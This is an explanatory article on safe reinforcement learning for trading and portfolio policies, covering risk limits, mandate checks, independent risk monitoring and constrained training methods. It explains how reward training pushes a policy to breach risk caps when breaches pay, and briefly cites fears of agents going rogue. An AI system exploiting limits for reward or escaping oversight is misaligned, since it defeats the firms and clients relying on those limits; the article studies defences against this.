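# Safe reinforcement learning for trading and portfolio policies: risk limits, audit and independent monitoring

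## Trading policies, risk limits and the people who enforce them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring the results of its actions and making the actions that scored well more likely. In finance, the program can choose how much of each asset a fund holds or how to split up a large order, and the score is usually some form of profit. Investment firms also work under risk limits, which are written caps on what a portfolio may hold or lose. Safe reinforcement learning for trading aims to produce programs that make money while staying within these limits, which a profit score alone does not enforce. The field draws on machine learning, control theory and risk management, and much of the difficulty comes from markets changing after training ends.

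### One day of allocation

An invented fund holds equities, bonds and gold. Its value peaked at $100m and is now $92m. On Tuesday evening the trading program receives the *state*, which consists of recent prices and volatility, the current weights (55% equities, 35% bonds, 10% gold) and perhaps the fund's earlier peak. It then chooses an *action*, the new weights 65/25/10. The fund sells $9.2m of bonds and buys $9.2m of equities. If trading costs 0.05% of the value traded, the two trades cost $9,200, or 0.01% of the fund. On Wednesday equities rise 1%, bonds fall 0.2% and gold rises 0.5%. The fund gains 0.65% before costs, and the *reward* is the 0.64% left after them. The *policy* is the rule that turned the state into the action. It is now usually a neural network whose parameters, or adjustable numbers, are set by training.

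*Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025), a review of 167 articles, describes financial decision-making as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. "Markov" means that the state is assumed to hold everything relevant to what happens next, though no list of market data fully does.

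Allocation is one of three common tasks, along with order execution and hedging. In order execution, somebody else has decided what to buy and the policy decides how to buy it. *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018), written by a JPMorgan trading team, describes the trade-off between buying quickly, which pushes the price up, and buying slowly, which leaves the client exposed while the price moves. In hedging, a bank that has sold an option, for example, keeps adjusting its holding of the underlying share, and the reward is higher when the combined position swings less after trading costs.

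These tasks pose very different problems for a risk manager. An execution policy is given a quantity and a deadline, so it usually fails by getting a poor price or leaving an order unfinished. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, point out that a policy with better average prices may still be unacceptable if it occasionally fails to complete an order meant to reduce risk. A hedging policy that fails leaves the bank with a risk it thought it had covered. An allocation policy chooses the exposure, and most of the limits in a fund's rules apply directly to its output.

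### How training changes the policy

Policy-gradient methods, the family most relevant here, use a policy that outputs a probability for each possible action. The program samples an action, observes what follows, and slightly adjusts its parameters to make actions with good results more probable and actions with bad results less so. In the simplest version, the result is the total reward, and training is notoriously unstable. RBC Borealis' *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, an account of Royal Bank of Canada's execution system, describes the usual remedy, in which a second network, the critic, predicts the total reward from the current state. Training then uses the difference, Ψ, between the observed reward and that prediction. Ψ is positive when the observed reward exceeds the prediction.

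Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice in trading papers and the one RBC made, also limits how far a single update can move the policy. Let *f* be the probability of the action under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(f\,\Psi,\ \mathrm{clip}(f,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\Psi\big),$$

where "clip" holds *f* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.30 and turned out well earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.36. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) recommends PPO for execution on these grounds, since a bad update could cost real money after deployment, and calls the updates conservative. That word can mislead. PPO is conservative about changes to the policy and indifferent to the riskiness of the positions. It can walk a policy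 towards a reckless portfolio in small, stable steps.

### Why a breach that pays becomes more likely

Suppose the fund's mandate, the written rules its portfolio must obey, caps equities at 60%. Tuesday's action broke the cap and earned 0.64%. Stopping at the cap, with weights of 60/30/10, would have earned 0.585% after costs. Now let the policy choose between only these two actions. Write *p* for the probability of the breach, *z* for the network output that controls it (so that *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*)), and r_b and r_c for the rewards of breaching and complying. The gradient that training follows is

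$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[p\,r_b+(1-p)\,r_c\big]=p(1-p)(r_b-r_c).$$

This is positive whenever the breach earns more, as it did on Wednesday by 0.055 percentage points, and it doesn't include the cap. The sign reverses on days when equities fall, so the effect of training depends on the average over the training data. If equities beat bonds over those years by more than the trading costs, repeated training drives *p* towards 1. The formula shows which way training pushes the policy, but how often a particular policy would break a particular limit has to be tested empirically.

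Bacoyannis and colleagues met the same problem in practice and borrowed a distinction from criminal law between actions that are bad in themselves and actions that are bad because they are prohibited. The program learns to avoid the first kind because they lead to losses. It cannot learn the prohibitions from its environment or its history, so developers have to build them in.

Risk limits can be put into the reward, but the policy will then breach a limit when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The reward function that Hoque and colleagues give as typical has separately weighted terms for return, risk, costs and compliance. If a breach reduces the reward by 0.05 points, the policy still gains from Wednesday's breach. A penalty of 0.06 would have deterred that breach, but the policy would still breach the limit in a state where its training data suggest that equities will beat bonds by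 more than 1.3 points. A penalty can work for some limits, but a limit that the firm may never exceed has to be enforced another way.

### Drawdown, value at risk and regime

*Drawdown* is the fall in a portfolio's value from its highest value so far, as a share of that peak. The example fund has a drawdown of 8%. Under a 10% limit, it could lose another $2m, or about 2.2% of its present value, before reaching the $90m floor. Drawdown depends on the path of a fund's value, so another fund worth $92m that has never been worth more has a drawdown of zero. A policy whose inputs don't include the earlier peak can't distinguish the two funds, so it can't account for how much more each could lose before reaching the limit.

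*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a small stated probability. If the fund's one-day 97.5% VaR is $1m, it should lose more than $1m on 2.5% of days, or about six trading days a year. A simple way to estimate VaR is to apply the last 1,000 days of market moves to today's holdings, sort the results, and take roughly the 25th-worst loss. VaR doesn't measure how bad the losses on those worst days get, so some funds also use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages them. Zhu and Cai note that VaR estimates depend on the tail of the distribution, where data are sparse.

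A *regime* is a period in which returns, volatility and correlations keep roughly the same statistical behaviour. A change of regime can push a fund over a risk limit, as a simplified example without gold shows. Equities have a daily volatility of 1% and bonds 0.4%. At the fund's original weights, with a correlation of −0.4 between the two (bonds tend to rise when equities fall), the portfolio's daily volatility is about 0.51%. If returns follow a normal distribution, its 97.5% VaR is about $0.92m. If the correlation then rises to +0.6 and nothing else changes, volatility rises to 0.64% and VaR to $1.16m. A fund with a $1m VaR limit would now be in breach without having sent an order, so even careful checks of the policy's trades would not have caught it.

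### Who enforces the limits

Firms commonly divide responsibility for limits among three groups, often called the "three lines of defence". The first is the trading desk, which takes the positions, answers for the profit and loss, and must keep its own trades within the limits. A learned policy belongs to the desk, and the people who trained it count as part of the desk for this purpose, whichever department employs them.

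The second group, the independent risk function, doesn't trade. It sets or approves the limits, calculates exposures from its own records of positions and prices, and typically reports to a chief risk officer outside the trading hierarchy. That reporting line matters most when the risk function tells the desk to cut a position that is making money. The third group, internal audit, periodically examines the other two and reports to the board or its audit committee.

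The desk's own controls should stop an order that would take equities to 65% of the portfolio, above the 60% cap, before it reaches the market. Researchers call software that blocks or changes such an order a shield. If the order does reach the market, the risk function finds the breach in its evening count, orders a sale and logs the breach. Some months later, an auditor picks the entry from the log and asks why the control failed, who knew, and whether anyone has fixed it.

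The separation of trading from risk control predates machine learning, but a learned policy can weaken it. If the risk function uses the desk's volatility forecast or relies on the policy's own record of its positions, a single error undermines both trading and risk control. Zhu and Cai propose a matching separation in software, in which the component that chooses positions cannot alter limits, deterministic code checks every order, and another component independently records inputs, approvals, orders and fills. Supervisors require regulated firms to maintain parts of this separation.

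### What firms actually run in late 2026

Learned policies trade real money, and the documented cases are mostly in trade execution. An early case is JPMorgan, which tested a program called LOXM in Europe and planned a global rollout by the end of 2017, according to Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017). FIA, the futures industry's trade body, later described the bank's use of reinforcement learning to place limit orders, which carry a worst acceptable price. Better evidence comes from the bank's own staff, Bacoyannis and colleagues, who wrote in 2018 that they were running the second generation of their order-placement engine and that its policy chose from a bounded set of actions.

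Royal Bank of Canada has published the fuller description, of its system Aiden. WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC’s Aiden project* (2021) reported that Aiden launched in autumn 2020 after five years of experiments with deep learning. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* dates a second algorithm to 2022. The network takes in several hundred features of the market and of its own recent behaviour, then chooses how aggressively to trade, from doing nothing to buying immediately at the seller's price. A separate system turns that choice into orders. The reward compares the prices Aiden got with the market's volume-weighted average price over the same period. An undated Risk.net article, *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, says the bank planned to extend the technology from equities to currencies and interest-rate products.

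In a launch announcement carried by Markets Media, RBC claimed a "new standard of execution excellence" and more than 32 million calculations per order, neither of which is evidence of better prices. The bank also said that Aiden learns from each of its previous actions, whereas the technical account describes training in a simulated market and a network that receives its own recent actions as input. A policy with fixed parameters can react to new data and still be the policy the firm tested, but one that keeps updating its parameters in live trading eventually becomes a policy nobody has approved. A risk manager would want to know which kind the desk is using. Outsiders can't easily find out, since a slide presentation by Taylor on the project describes even the choice of input features as a core trade secret.

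Companies in other industries have also given their policies a bounded role, as both banks did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how Meta used reinforcement learning to tune a couple of dozen parameters of an advertising-bid formula it already trusted, then put only the tuned values into production. This improved the platform's performance metric by about 0.17%. The survey's chapter on field deployments has sections on recommendations, bidding, pricing and inventory, but none on trading.

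There is little public evidence on policies that choose the portfolio. Zhu and Cai, whose review covers the period to 31 August 2026, found strong historical simulations of learned allocation but few audited records of live capital. They add that private firms may have better evidence than they publish. Automated trading is also a much wider category than learned trading. *Traders see AI everywhere, all at once* (The DESK, 2026) reports that Aberdeen Investments has let some trades through without human handling since 2023, mainly for index-tracking funds and small orders, but nothing in the article suggests that these trades use reinforcement learning. The clearest recent growth in delegated authority involves language models and retail customers. The broker Robinhood reported in July 2026 that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts in which an AI agent can place orders, holding a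 little over $100m. That is roughly $1,000 per account. Zhu and Cai caution that the account total does not show how many are active or profitable.

Professional traders don't expect AI agents to take over their work soon. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, published by Risk.net in November 2026, St. Clair (2026) reports that they cite the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious stake in this view. In another Risk.net article, *AI could shrink trader roles*, senior managers at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset-management arm name hedging, the management of risk positions and bond markets as ready for automation. The article raises the prospect of eight agents, an AI engineer and one supervising risk manager replacing ten traders. That risk manager would presumably sit on the desk, so the firm would still need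 an independent one. Claims about adoption deserve some suspicion in either direction, because the industry has neither a clear definition of adoption nor a way to measure the return, as Alexander and Xiao (2026) observe in *An agentic bank?*.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* covers remarks that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made at a central-banking conference in 2026. She said firms currently use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also thought that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. If she is right, risk limits will have to work on orders that no person has looked at.

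## Writing a mandate as limits that software can check

The first step is to rewrite the mandate as a list of tests, each with a yes-or-no answer for a particular order or portfolio at a particular moment. A compliance officer can judge whether a portfolio complies with a rule such as "the fund will avoid excessive exposure to equities", but a program that checks orders needs a specified number to compute and a limit to compare it with.

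The raw material is usually an investment policy statement, in which the client and the manager agree in advance on the permitted asset classes and a range for each. Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, turn each rule of such a statement into a measurement *g* of the portfolio weights *w* and a threshold τ. Every rule is a ceiling or a floor, and its *slack* is

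$$s(w)=\begin{cases}\tau-g(w)&\text{for a ceiling,}\\ g(w)-\tau&\text{for a floor.}\end{cases}$$

The portfolio passes when the slack is zero or more. With equities at 55%, the example fund has 5 points of slack under its 60% cap. Tuesday's move to 65% would take the slack to −5.

Agreeing on *g* takes work because the terms of a limit can be ambiguous. Suppose a fund has net assets of $92m, borrows $10m and holds $58m of equities. Equities make up 63% of its net assets but 57% of its gross assets, so the fund breaches a 60% cap only if the cap is based on net assets. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, requires a fund's documents to specify the basis for each numerical rule. The requirement appears in its Circular 24/856, which took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Harneys. Someone also has to decide whether "equities" includes equity futures and convertible bonds.

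The example fund's mandate contains five limits:

| Limit | Test | Data the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equities at most 60% of the fund | equity weight ≤ 0.60 | Weights |
| Sell prices at most 0.5% below the best bid | order price ≥ 0.995 × best bid | Order and current quote |
| At most 10% of market volume | fund's volume ≤ 0.10 × market volume | Order and recent trades |
| Drawdown at most 10% | drawdown ≤ 0.10 | Fund's value since its peak |
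| One-day 97.5% CVaR at most 2% of value | CVaR ≤ 0.02 × fund value | Forecast distribution of losses |

### Sorting limits by the data they need

The easiest limits to check need only the order or the portfolio weights. A cap on a sector or asset class limits the sum of its members' weights, Σ *w*ᵢ ≤ τ. For orders, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the European rules on algorithmic trading, requires investment firms to set a maximum value and volume, limit the number of messages they send, and use price collars, which block or cancel orders outside set prices. Exchanges run similar checks under the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, so an exchange can reject an order that passed the firm's own checks.

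A limit on concentration also needs only the weights. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared weights:

$$H=\sum_i w_i^2.$$

*H* is 1 for a portfolio with a single asset and 1/*n* for one spread equally over *n* assets. At 55/35/10 the example fund has *H* = 0.3025 + 0.1225 + 0.01 = 0.435, about as concentrated as 2.3 equal holdings. A cap on *H* means little unless the mandate defines what counts as one asset *i*, because *H* depends heavily on that definition. If the equities consist of 100 equal shareholdings and each counts as a separate asset, their contribution drops from 0.3025 to about 0.003 and *H* falls to 0.136.

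Yıldız and colleagues can evaluate their rules from the weights alone because they assume a price-taker, whose trades don't move prices and which always gets the weights it requests. Real orders may be only partly filled. If the fund buys equities worth 5% of its value and the matching bond sale fails, it ends the day with borrowed money and a portfolio that no one tested against the rules.

Leverage is one of the limits that also need current market data. It is the total size of all positions relative to net assets,

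$$\text{leverage}=\frac{\sum_i |x_i|}{V},$$

where *x*ᵢ is the market value of position *i* (for a derivative, the value of the underlying exposure) and *V* is the fund's net assets. The fund above that borrowed $10m has a leverage of 102/92, or 1.11. A limit on the share of traded volume divides the fund's own volume by the market's over the same window. The choice of window matters because nobody knows a day's total volume until the close. A program can instead count the last five minutes. If 100,000 shares changed hands, including the fund's own, the fund may account for 10,000 of them.

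Checking an order against a fixed price floor requires only the order, but the example fund's collar moves with the best bid, so checking it also requires a live quote. Each sale can push the bid down, and the collar with it, which allows the next order to be priced another 0.5% lower. Twenty such steps lower the price by 9.5%, even though every order passes the check. The European rule addresses this by requiring collars both on each order and over a period of time.

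Drawdown needs the portfolio's history. If *U* is the value of one unit of the fund, the drawdown on day *t* is

$$D_t=1-\frac{U_t}{\max_{s\le t}U_s}.$$

Measuring drawdown by value per unit avoids false alarms when clients withdraw money. If a client withdraws $5m from the example fund, its total value falls from $92m to $87m, which looks like a 13% drawdown even though the portfolio has lost nothing further. The mandate also needs to specify which prices set the peak. A fund that closed at a high of $100m may have reached $101m that afternoon, so its drawdown today is 8% from the closing peak or 8.9% from the intraday peak.

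VaR and CVaR depend on a forecast. Let *L* be the loss over the next day and α the confidence level, here 0.975. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=\min\{\ell: P(L\le \ell)\ge\alpha\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u\,du.$$

The example fund's CVaR (the average in the second formula) is about 1.2% of its value under the earlier simplified assumptions, with the correlation still at −0.4. If equity and bond volatility both doubled, the CVaR would rise to 2.4%, and the same weights would fail the test.

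Someone has to estimate the probability *P*, because no market feed supplies it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on funds' use of derivatives defines VaR as "an estimate of potential losses" over a specified horizon at a given confidence level, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Rule 18f-4 Concerning Registered Funds' Use of Derivatives* (2020). Two competent risk teams could follow that definition with different models and disagree about whether the same portfolio breaches its limit. A mandate with a VaR or CVaR limit therefore has to specify the model, or at least name someone outside the trading desk to choose it.

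### Hard and soft limits

A failed test has to have a consequence. For a hard limit, one that the fund may never exceed whatever the return, software stops the order. A soft limit allows a breach if someone flags and justifies it. (In training, a soft limit can also take the form of a cost.)

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) combines hard and soft limits in one investment policy statement. The statement governs 44 software agents, built around language models, that together choose a long-term mix of assets. The hard limits are that the agents may hold only 18 listed asset classes and that expected tracking error against a 60/40 equity-bond benchmark may not exceed 6%. Tracking error is the volatility of the difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's. The soft limits are a return of 3–4% above inflation, volatility between 8% and 12%, and a drawdown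 of at most 25%. An agent acting as chief risk officer enforces the hard limits, and the agent that assembles the final portfolio must report any missed soft limit in a memo to the investment committee.

In the illustrative run from March 2026 that Ang and colleagues published, the portfolio missed two soft limits. Its expected volatility was 7.54%, below the 8% floor, and an investor who had held the same weights from 1996 to 2026 would have had a drawdown of 25.6%, above the 25% limit. The volatility miss is a reasonable argument for soft limits, because a hard floor would have forced the program to buy riskier assets late in an economic cycle. The drawdown miss is harder to justify, because the client may well have intended 25% as a firm maximum.

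A hard limit can still depend on an uncertain measurement, because "hard" describes only the response to a failed test. The portfolio's expected tracking error of 2.41% is well below its hard ceiling, but it is calculated from an estimated covariance matrix, and the realised tracking error could be much higher.

Software can also check a soft limit by testing whether the measurement is outside its range and, if so, whether the log contains a written reason and a named person's decision on it. Ang and colleagues worry that a committee will approve such memos without scrutiny, and suggest requiring it to record a response to each deviation. Their agents write out their reasoning, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning typically outputs only portfolio weights. Somebody on the desk therefore has to supply the justification, which shouldn't simply cite the network's output.

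In the example fund, the equity cap, the drawdown limit, the price collar and the volume cap are hard limits. The CVaR limit is soft because a change of model alone can trigger a breach. The desk must explain any breach to the risk function within one business day.

### Breaches without a trade

Suppose the fund complied on Tuesday by stopping at weights of 60/30/10. Equities then rise 10% while bonds and gold stay flat. The equity weight becomes

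$$\frac{0.60\times 1.10}{0.60\times 1.10+0.30+0.10}=\frac{0.66}{1.06}\approx 62.3\%.$$

The fund has exceeded its hard limit of 60% in equities, although nobody has sent an order. Gains have raised its value from $92m to about $97.5m and reduced its drawdown from 8% to 2.5%, moving it further inside its hard drawdown limit. To get back to 60% in equities, it must sell about $2.2m of them and put the proceeds into bonds or gold.

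The CSSF calls such a breach passive, meaning that it arose for reasons beyond the fund's control. Active breaches include those caused by the fund's own transactions, even through human error or an IT failure, and foreseeable or avoidable breaches that the fund failed to act on. After an active breach, a fund with liquid assets must correct its position directly. It is entitled to compensation for any loss and keeps any profit. After a passive breach, the managers have "a reasonable period of time" to correct the position, must weigh the investors' interests, and needn't notify the regulator. The checks after each trade must determine whether a breach is active or passive.

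The wording on foreseeable breaches matters for learned policies because a policy that earns more by holding more equities is rewarded for sitting exactly at the cap. From there, any day on which equities outperform the rest of the portfolio causes a breach, and after many such days a supervisor could fairly question whether the breaches were unforeseeable. To stay within the 60% cap when equities rise by *r* and other assets stay flat, the fund has to start with an equity weight of no more than 0.60/(1 + 0.40*r*), which is 57.7% for a 10% rise. The firm can write this lower figure into the mandate as a soft limit inside the hard one.

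Whether a breach is recorded may depend on when the limit is checked. If a jump in equities at eleven pushes a portfolio over its equity limit and prices fall back by the close, a continuous check records a breach that a closing check misses. The CSSF requires funds to comply at all times in principle, but it usually accepts a check of percentage limits each time the fund calculates its net asset value. It expects more from funds that trade heavily between those calculations, as many policies that rebalance during the day would. In the United States, the SEC requires funds subject to its VaR limit to test compliance at least once each business day.

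The SEC's rules also include written cure periods. The relative version of its VaR limit caps a fund's VaR at 200% or 250% of a reference portfolio's, depending on the fund. A fund that finds it is over the limit and doesn't get back under it within five business days must file a report. The National Law Review describes a longer procedure for funds that use few derivatives. If their derivatives exposure stays above 10% of net assets for five business days, the adviser must tell the board in writing whether it will cut the exposure within 30 days or set up a full risk programme. Both procedures give the fund time to trade without panic and set a deadline for telling someone senior.

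The example fund checks its equity cap before each order and again at every close. After a passive breach it has five business days to return to 60%, and it may not buy equities in the meantime. This requires a small change to the order test. If software demanded non-negative slack after every order, it would block a sale that took equities from 62.3% to 61%, because the fund would still be over its cap. The test should instead be

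$$s_{\text{after}}\ \ge\ \min(0,\ s_{\text{before}}),$$

which lets the fund work its way back in stages and rejects any order that creates a breach or deepens one.

A drawdown limit needs a prescribed response instead of the cure period that other limits have, because no trade can cure a drawdown breach. If the fund falls to $89m, selling everything still leaves it 11% below its peak, and a fund in cash has little prospect of recovering. In the example fund, the desk must stop adding risk once the limit is broken, and the client decides whether to continue and which peak to measure later drawdowns from.

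### Rules that no portfolio can satisfy

Clients, lawyers and risk committees add rules over the years, and those rules may conflict. *Simplex Decomposition for Portfolio Allocation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Winkel, Strauß and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for conflicts that can be done by hand. In a fully invested fund with no short positions, a cap on one group of assets is the same as a floor on the combined weight of all the others, so every cap can be rewritten as a floor. If two floors add up to more than 100%, the excess must be held in assets that belong to both groups. If the groups share no assets, the rules conflict.

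Imagine that the example fund's client, worried about inflation, asks for at least 65% in equities and gold together. The 60% equity cap amounts to a floor of 40% on bonds and gold. The floors sum to 105%, so at least 5% of the fund must be in gold, the only asset in both groups. That works until someone adds a third rule that caps gold at 3%. Any two of these rules are compatible, yet no portfolio satisfies all three. Writing *E* and *G* for the percentages in equities and gold, the three slacks add up to

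$$(60-E)+(E+G-65)+(3-G)=-2.$$

The weights cancel. Whatever the fund holds, the slacks sum to −2 points, so at least one of them must be negative.

Few people would spot this in a mandate with forty rules, but a solver will. It looks for the weights that make the smallest slack as large as possible:

$$\max_{w}\ \min_{r}\ s_r(w)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad w_i\ge 0.$$

A negative result proves that the rules conflict, and its size measures how badly. Here the result is −0.67 points, reached with 60.67% in equities and 3.67% in gold. With caps and floors on weights, the problem is a linear program, which an ordinary computer solves almost instantly. Adding a ceiling on *H* keeps the problem convex and still easy to solve.

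Yıldız and colleagues point out that checking whether any portfolio can satisfy every set of rules takes almost no effort and can be done before training. They designed their own mandate, whose six rules change with the market regime, to fail this check. Equities must be at least 40% of the fund in a bull market and at most 30% in a crisis. Each regime's rules can be met separately, but no portfolio meets both sets. When the regime label changes from bull market to crisis, a compliant fund is therefore in breach even if prices have not moved, and it has to sell equities worth at least 10% of its value. A mandate of this type needs a cure period to give the fund time to comply after a switch.

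### Which rule gives way

Order limits can conflict with portfolio limits even when a compliant portfolio exists, because the fund may be unable to reach it in time. If the fund's shares are thinly traded, with $15m changing hands a day, the 10% volume cap lets it sell $1.5m a day. Curing the passive breach above requires a sale of $2.2m, which takes two days. But if volatility jumps and the fund has to cut equities from 55% to 35% of its $92m to bring CVaR back under its limit, it must sell $18.4m. That takes thirteen trading days, so the fund could not meet a five-day cure period. Whoever writes the mandate can check for this beforehand by dividing the largest plausible sale by the permitted daily volume. The sale may take longer than this calculation suggests, because volume may fall just when the fund needs to sell and the price collar can slow it further.

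Article 57 of *Directive 2009/65/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which governs the investment funds known as UCITS, covers funds that exceed their limits for reasons beyond their control. Such a fund must make remedying the breach "a priority objective for its sales transactions", taking due account of its investors' interests. This puts correcting the breach ahead of seeking returns, but the reference to investors' interests suggests that the fund should not sell assets regardless of price.

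The example fund's mandate follows the same order, with the price collar and volume cap first, then the equity cap and drawdown limit, then CVaR, and finally return. Because the volume cap ranks above the drawdown limit, the fund sells more slowly in a falling market and may lose more as a result. A client who fears that outcome more than a bad sale price could let the head of risk raise the volume cap in an emergency, for a stated period and up to a stated figure. Checks that the law or the exchange imposes apply either way.

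A ranking also lets the software choose a portfolio when none complies with every rule. The software satisfies the highest-ranked rules first and then comes as close as it can to the next. If the client in the gold example ranks the two caps above the inflation rule, the closest permitted portfolio has 60% in equities, 37% in bonds and 3% in gold. It misses the 65% floor by two points. The software logs the miss, and the client can accept it or change a rule to resolve it.

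## Training a policy to stay within its limits

Once a mandate is written as a list of tests, developers can use them during training so that the policy learns to propose portfolios that pass. The easiest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a portfolio fails a test. A second approach sets a limit on breaches and adjusts the penalty until the policy stays within it. A third trains the policy on the probability that its action is permitted.

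### A fixed penalty in the reward

Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, used PPO to train a policy that trades 30 shares from the NASDAQ-100 index. The reward for day *t* was

$$r_t = 10^{-4}\,\frac{\Delta W_t}{W_0}-0.1\,D_t^2,$$

where Δ*W*ₜ is the day's change in the portfolio's value, *W*₀ is its starting value and *D*ₜ is the drawdown. At a drawdown of 8%, the penalty is 0.00064, which is 640 times the reward for a gain of 1% of the starting value.

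The formula contains no drawdown limit, even though it looks severe. The saved models carry the prefix "CPPO", which elsewhere stands for a constrained form of PPO. Yerra and Allam say they kept the prefix for compatibility and that the method is "not Lagrangian constrained optimisation". A risk manager who relied on the file name would wrongly conclude that the policy was trained under a constraint.

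In the test years, 2019 to 2023, the policy's largest drawdown was 42.5%. A portfolio holding the same 30 shares in equal amounts had a largest drawdown of 36.7% and earned more (244% against 190%). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, since the policy might have done even worse without it. But the design has an obvious gap, because the policy's inputs (cash, prices, holdings, technical indicators and scores for news) leave out the earlier peak that its penalty depends on.

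The penalty can also favour risk. Yerra and Allam expect a deeper drawdown to create more pressure to reduce exposure, but a fund in cash stays in drawdown and keeps incurring the penalty. Compare cash with an asset whose daily return averages 0.05% with a volatility of 1%. If μ and σ are these two figures, one day in the asset changes the expected squared drawdown from *D*² to

$$\big(D-(1-D)\mu\big)^2+(1-D)^2\sigma^2 .$$

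The expected penalty is lower for holding cash than for holding the asset until the drawdown reaches about 9%. Beyond that, it is lower for the asset, because the prospect of recovery outweighs the added variance. In a fund with a 10% drawdown limit, this penalty would start to encourage the policy to take risk just before it reached the limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. As a simple version of their first argument, suppose that each percentage point moved from bonds to equities adds 0.03 points to expected annual return, and that the reward subtracts an amount *c* for each point of equities held. The best policy holds 100% equities if *c* is below 0.03 and none if *c* is above it. No value of *c* makes 60% the single best allocation. Ramirez and colleagues prove a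 stronger result for a curved problem, in which every penalty coefficient leads either to a breach or to needless caution.

Tuning also takes a lot of computation, because the developer learns what level of compliance a coefficient produces only after training. In one of the paper's examples, finding a coefficient that made at least half of a neural network's parameters zero took seven full training runs. The paper's point about accountability should worry a risk manager most. Lowering a penalty coefficient has much the same effect as raising a drawdown limit from 10% to 12%, but it can pass for routine tuning, while the higher limit is a visible change to the mandate.

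Their criticism doesn't apply to penalties on only the amount above a limit. In the equity example, a penalty of more than 0.03 on each point above 60% would stop the policy exactly at the cap. Like any penalty, it fails when the expected gain from a breach exceeds it.

### A budget and a multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the requirement separate from the reward. Alongside the reward, each step has a cost, such as 1 on a day when the portfolio breaches the mandate and 0 otherwise. Let θ be the policy's parameters, *J*(θ) its expected total reward, *J*_C(θ) its expected total cost, and *d* the budget. The problem is

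$$\max_\theta J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le d .$$

The usual way to solve it is to combine the two quantities in a Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=J(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

and to look for the θ that maximises $\mathcal L$ after λ, the multiplier, has made it as small as possible. If a policy exceeds the budget, increasing λ can lower $\mathcal L$ without limit, so that policy cannot be the answer. If a policy is under budget, the smallest value of $\mathcal L$ occurs at λ = 0 and equals the reward. The best policy by this measure is therefore the best one within the budget.

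Training alternates between the two variables. The policy follows the gradient ∇*J* − λ∇*J*_C, which is the gradient for a reward with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The multiplier then moves against its own gradient, which gives the update

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+K_I\,(J_C(\theta_k)-d)\big),$$

where *K*_I sets the step size. The penalty thus rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Small steps are necessary because, for a given policy, $\mathcal L$ is a straight line in λ. An exact solution would jump between zero and the largest permitted value, which Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a "bang-bang" response.

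### Why the multiplier oscillates

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this update as integral control, an engineering method that sets a control by adding up past errors. The update reacts late because the multiplier keeps rising for as long as the cost exceeds the budget *d*, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to *d*.

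In an invented example, the budget is 12 breach days a year and the policy starts at 12 with λ = 0. In each round of training, pursuing return adds 4 breach days and the multiplier removes 8λ, so a λ of 0.5 would hold breach days steady. With *K*_I = 0.02, they rise to 22 in round 4. They fall below 12 in round 8, but by then λ is about 1.0, twice what is needed, so they keep falling, to 2 in round 12. The multiplier then falls to zero, and the cycle starts again.

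Stooke and colleagues derive the same behaviour from the general equations. They treat training as continuous and define *g* = *J*_C − *d*. The multiplier changes at a rate proportional to *g* and affects how fast θ changes. Combining these two relationships gives an equation for the acceleration of θ that describes an oscillator. Whether the swings die out depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, which developers don't control.

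They therefore add two terms to the multiplier:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\max(0,\,J_{C,k}-J_{C,k-1})\big).$$

Here Δₖ is the current excess over the budget and *I*ₖ is the running sum of past excesses, which cannot go below zero. The *proportional* term, with gain *K*_P, raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it as the excess shrinks, which damps the swings. In the example, a *K*_P of 0.05 reduces the peak from 22 breach days to 18 and raises the next low from 2 to 11. The *derivative* term, with gain *K*_D, raises the penalty whenever the cost is rising, even below the budget, which slows the approach to the limit. Because this term can also respond to noise in the cost estimate, Stooke and colleagues smoothed the estimate. In simulated robot tasks, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and the derivative term prevented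 overshoot in a task where the other two terms had not.

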